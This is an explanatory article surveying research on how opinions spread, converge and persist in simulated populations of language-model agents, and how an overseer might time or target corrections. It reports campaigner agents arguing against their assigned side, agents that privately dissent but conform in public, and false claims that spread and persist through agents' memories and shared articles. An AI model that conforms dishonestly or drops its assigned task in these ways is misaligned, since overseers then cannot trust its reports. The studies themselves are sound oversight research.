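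An overseer who does use rewards can test whether it is safe to stop them. The company could withdraw the extra points from one group of agents for a few nights, keep them for a similar group, and prevent the two groups from copying each other. If the first group stops recording sources, the reward ended too soon, even if 96% of its agents were recording them on the day the reward ended.

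## Simulated populations of language models: early, steady or late messages

Payments change behaviour only where agents copy whoever scores best. Language-model agents also respond to what they read, so an overseer can try to change their minds with messages. An overseer with a limited number of messages can send them all at once, steadily over time, or only after the agents have talked among themselves. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) compares these schedules in a simulated population and measures how opinions change when nobody intervenes.

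### Thirty agents and two campaigns

All 30 agents ran on the same language model, with different personas (age, occupation, writing style and so on). Every round, each agent read the posts of four others and rewrote a short statement of its own opinion, with its original statement still in view. The researchers assigned the starting attitudes, with more agents rejecting the claim under discussion than accepting it. In a pilot where agents chose their own opening opinions, all of them hedged.

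Two more agents ran campaigns, a *proponent* that had to argue that the claim was true and a *challenger* that had to argue that it was false. Each could make 250 deliveries, and each delivery showed a message to one randomly chosen agent. The campaign period lasted 25 rounds, followed by eight rounds without campaign messages to show whether the effects lasted. An early campaign used all its deliveries in rounds 1–9 and a late one in rounds 17–25, reaching about 28 of the 30 agents each round. A steady campaign reached ten agents in each of the 25 rounds.

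After each run, a separate language model read the opinions and scored them from −1 (full rejection) to 1 (full acceptance). The agents and campaigners never saw the scores, so the scoring could not influence the discussion. A larger model rescored a sample of 320 opinions and put 86% of them in the same band (rejecting, undecided or accepting), but no person checked the scores.

Each run with a campaign had a baseline run with the same network, personas and starting attitudes. A campaign's effect is the average opinion in its run minus the average in the baseline run.

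### How opinions move without a campaign

Over 33 rounds of the baseline runs, the average opinion fell by 0.15 on the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and rose by 0.15 on the true claim that vaccination has greatly reduced child deaths. The changes for the other six claims were between these two. In the contests over MMR, roughly two fifths of the total change in opinion would have happened without any campaign, so an overseer who compared only the opinions before and after would have greatly overestimated the messages' effect.

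Opinions also became more alike. The baseline populations lost 29–45% of the variance in their opinions on every claim, and the size of the loss had little to do with how far the average moved. Disagreement can disappear without changing the average, as when half of a group starts at 0.5, half starts at −0.5, and everyone ends at 0. Every campaign reduced the variance further, whichever way it pushed opinions.

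Campaigners often argued against the side they were instructed to take. On MMR, 97% of the proponent's messages argued that the claim was false, so both campaigners were arguing against it. On childhood vaccination, the challenger argued for the claim in 58% of its messages. An overseer who asks an agent to write corrections for the others should therefore read them before they go out.

### Why no pair of schedules was stable

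Nasim and Fay compared schedules using the claim that economic growth can be fully separated from carbon emissions, because opinions on it drifted least and both campaigners mostly argued their assigned side. The table shows how far the average opinion ended above the baseline when each side sent its messages either early or late. The proponent tries to raise this number and the challenger tries to lower it. Three of the values are as reported, and the fourth is calculated from the reported average difference between overlapping and non-overlapping campaigns.

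| | Challenger early | Challenger late |
|---|---|---|
| Proponent early | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Proponent late | about 0.09 | 0.03 |

A *pure-strategy equilibrium* is a pair of fixed schedules that neither side could improve on by changing only its own. None of the four cells qualifies. If both sides spend early, the proponent can raise the result from 0.06 to 0.09 by switching to late. The challenger then switches to late and lowers it to 0.03. The proponent returns to early and raises it to 0.15, and the challenger also returns to early, which brings the result back to 0.06.

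Adding the steady schedule did not help. It was never the best reply to any schedule the other side used, although a proponent who sent messages late gained 0.13 against a challenger who sent them steadily.

Each side can still protect itself by choosing its timing at random. If early and late were the only choices, a proponent who randomly picked early 40% of the time would average about 0.08 whatever the challenger did. The challenger could hold the proponent to that average by randomly picking early 80% of the time.

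Those percentages depend on the values in the table, which are imprecise. Most cells are based on eight runs, with margins of error from 0.03 to 0.10, so the true order of 0.06 and 0.09 could be reversed. When the researchers resampled their runs, 81% of the resulting tables had no stable pair, but about 19% did. Across all nine combinations of schedules, the proponent gained 0.042 more on average when the schedules differed, but the interval for that figure just reaches zero. The pattern did recur when the researchers repeated the early and late contests on the vaccination claim, and again in a network split into two opposed communities.

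Nasim and Fay also replayed the same deliveries to simulated agents whose opinions were single numbers. Each agent moved towards neighbours with similar numbers, shifted by about 0.1 for every message, and then went 30% of the way back to its starting opinion. This time, both sides did best by sending their messages late, and that pair of strategies was stable in every resample. The return to the starting opinion favours late messages, since with that effect alone, only 0.3% of the shift from a round 9 message would remain by round 25. It can't be the whole reason, because late messages still won when the researchers removed the return.

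Among the language-model agents, most effects lasted through the eight quiet rounds. The exceptions were the proponent's small gains on two doubtful claims, that genetically modified food and 5G networks are dangerous, which disappeared once the messages stopped. A message that goes against the model's existing beliefs may need repeating.

### An overseer without an opponent

The experiment can't show whether a lone overseer should write early or late, because it compared schedules only in runs with two campaigns. The runs with one campaign all used the same schedule. The experiment also doesn't provide a rule for an overseer who faces an opponent. The proponent gained by writing in different rounds from the challenger, while the challenger gained by writing in the same rounds as the proponent. Someone correcting a mistake could be in either position, depending on whether the agents believe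 a false claim or doubt a true one.

In most companies, the closest thing to an opponent is a source that keeps repeating an error, such as a nightly job that restores an outdated price guide. The job does not adapt to the overseer, so the overseer has no need to plan around its responses. A correction sent at noon will last until the job runs again, so the overseer should switch the job off rather than look for the best time to send corrections.

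The challenger also picked its targets at random. In the divided network, its effect on the average shrank from −0.087 to −0.032 because many of its messages went to agents that already agreed with it. An overseer can write to just the agents that hold the mistaken belief.

An earlier experiment modestly supports using more resources early. In *Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation* (Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim, 2025), a debunker with limited resources broadcast messages to 50 numerical agents. Making its messages up to 20% stronger in the first 20 rounds raised its peak support from 50% to 52% of the population. The stronger messages used up its resources so quickly that the researchers cut these runs from 100 rounds to 50. The gain of two percentage points is small given that the debunker would have no resources left to respond to a later problem.

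### One dissenting voice

The content of a message may matter more than its timing. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) had 20 agents discuss a policy such as a compulsory return to the office. Sixteen were told they privately opposed the policy, and four supported it. The opponents were also given the goal of fitting in and told why most people seemed to be in favour. Across eight models, 64–94% of the opponents failed to voice their opposition in public. When YS removed both the goal and the explanation, 52–92% still failed to do so.

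One dissenting message appeared after two rounds of discussion, and the discussion then continued for two more rounds. YS counted a cascade when the share of opponents speaking out rose by more than 30 percentage points. Four of the models received three versions of the message, each in 100 scenarios.

| Message | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini | Kimi-K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have concerns. Am I the only one? | 48% | 9% | 14% | 0% |
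| Several people have told me privately that they share my concerns | 64% | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| An anonymous poll shows that 80% of us oppose this | 25% | 36% | 8% | 0% |

The moderate hint worked best for GPT-4o and Llama, and the poll did worse even though its figure was correct. The gap is far too large to be chance for GPT-4o, but chance could explain it for Llama. GPT-4o mini responded slightly better to the weakest message, though that could also be chance. Kimi-K2.7 never produced a cascade. An overseer who changes models may therefore find that a message that used to work no longer does.

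The experiment had no baseline in which the discussion continued without a dissenter, so some of the cascades might have happened anyway. The scoring relied on keywords such as "oppose" and "concerns" and matched human judgments in 82% of the cases checked. The dissenter was an ordinary participant, whereas an overseer can give instructions.

The most useful finding for an overseer is that the agents stated their opposition when YS asked them in private, before the discussion. If the billing agents doubt the note on prices, the overseer is unlikely to learn this from a shared channel. The overseer could ask several agents separately, before they see one another's answers.

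### Whether cascades correct themselves

Waiting makes sense if a group that has gone wrong tends to correct itself. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. In one "world" the agents chose independently, which gave a baseline for each song's appeal. In 16 others, each with 720 agents, they saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. Eight of those worlds also listed the most recommended songs first.

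A world corrected itself if its second-half choices matched the independent ranking more closely than its first-half choices. In the original human data, this happened in 15 of 16 worlds. Among 13 language models, the match improved in some cases and worsened in others, and the average change was close to zero when the list was ordered by popularity.

The first few choices often decided the outcome. The table shows how strongly two predictors correlated with a song's popularity in the worlds with ordered lists. A perfect correlation would be 1.

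| Population | Choices of the first 30 | Independent appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.12 |

In the Gemma population, the first 4% of agents more or less set the ranking for everyone after them. More capable models followed the crowd less, so newer ones may do better still. But the capable models did not reliably correct themselves either, perhaps partly because a population such as GPT-5's never strayed far from its independent ranking and so had less to correct.

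The comparison with people is loose, because the human participants listened to and downloaded real songs, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Correction might also have come after more than 720 agents. There is also no right answer about which song is best, so an agent that doubts the crowd can't check whether the crowd is wrong.

Groups sometimes recover from a wrong majority view when the answer can be checked. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, ran about 10,000 groups, typically of 32 agents, for eight rounds of discussion. On competition mathematics problems with two possible answers, majorities that started out wrong switched to the correct answer more often than the reverse, and agents with the correct answer had the most influence on the others. On political statements, which no calculation could settle, discussion often moved the groups toward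 the political right.

*One Axis, No Brake* (2026) reports a less hopeful result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Groups that started mostly right ended with 71–100% accuracy, but those that started mostly wrong ended with 0–32%. Members tended to make the same mistake, so few could correct the others.

### When a wrong consensus lasts

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, offer a formula that helps to explain when groups recover. They repeatedly showed an agent the opinions of everyone else and asked it to choose between two positions. The chance that it chose the first was close to

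½(1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]),

where *m* runs from −1 (everyone holds the second position) to 1 (everyone holds the first), β is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the model's own lean towards the first position. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose β = 2 and every agent holds the second position, although the model leans towards the first. If the lean is weak, with *h* = 0.1, each agent has only a 3% chance of switching when its turn comes, and the group settles with 3–4% dissenting. If *h* is 0.5, the chance starts at 12% and rises to 26% once 12% of agents have switched, and the whole group soon goes over to the first position. For β = 2, the group goes over if the lean is above about 0.27. This threshold determines whether an established error will last, unlike the spread threshold for cooperating agents, which determines whether a rare error will grow.

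De Marzo and colleagues confirmed the difference by adding stubborn agents and later removing them. On one pair of opposed political opinions, 35 stubborn agents moved a population of 50 to a new position, and it stayed there after they were removed. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the model's lean was so strong that even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For one of the nine models, a consensus against the model's own lean can last on more than 60 of 100 opinion pairs.

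Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found the same persistence in populations of 30 agents that knew only how many of their peers accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature. The forecast spread only when permanent believers made up a substantial part of the group, but the whole group then continued to accept it after all of them had gone. By contrast, when payments for cooperation stopped at 96%, defection returned. Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that such a consensus is much harder to remove than to establish. However, they only withdrew support for the belief, without trying to correct it, and they tested only two small models.

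### After the source has gone

Memories and shared documents give agents more ways to preserve an error. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave groups of six agents a small simulated web to search and gave each agent a private memory. One agent promoted an invented claim, such as the existence of a product that nobody makes. Agents that accepted the claim published articles supporting it, which the others could find. When asked about the claims in isolation, ten models accepted at most 9% of them. After ten rounds in a group, acceptance ranged from about 34% to 96%, depending on the model and the network.

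In a test with two of the models, the promoter fell silent halfway through. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points, because the articles and memories remained. The researchers then compared ways to reduce acceptance.

| Measure | When it applied | Agents accepting the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84% |
| Labels on official sources | throughout | 83% |
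| General reminder to judge the evidence | throughout | 80% |
| Articles refuting the claim | from round 6 | 57% |
| Correction sent to every agent | from round 6 | 28% |

The early measures were general, the late ones named the false claim, and nobody tested a specific correction in round 1, so these results don't show that late corrections work better than early ones. The correction sent to everyone probably did better than the articles because every agent received it, while an article was seen only if it took one of the three places in the search results. Even with that correction, more than a quarter of the agents still believed the claim.

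### What this means for waiting

In the rule for deciding whether to wait, *s*, the chance of self-correction, represents everything these experiments measured. It can be fairly high when agents can check the answer and lean towards the right one. It is close to zero when they all share the mistake or can rely only on one another. If intervening costs $40 and *s* falls from 60% to 5%, the largest repair bill worth risking drops from $100 to $42, so waiting becomes the worse choice if the error spreads almost any further in the meantime.

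An overseer can estimate *s* by creating a small independent world. For the note about dollars, the overseer would start ten fresh agents that have read the old system's documentation but not the note, and ask each one for the unit. If nine answer "cents", the population has some chance of recovering, provided its members still consult the documentation. If the answers are split, the agents don't favor either unit on their own, and the note will probably stand until someone corrects it.

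The best time to look is before the agents have agreed. In the debates examined in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, groups that had agreed too early later ignored a correction in 16.5% of cases, about 1.6 times the usual rate. Premature agreement is hard to detect automatically, since simple rules flagged nearly every debate and a language model asked to detect it did little better than chance. An overseer with 30 reviews a day can't act on a warning from every discussion. But before any agent reads the shared file, the overseer can have each one record its own answers to the few questions on which most of the work depends.
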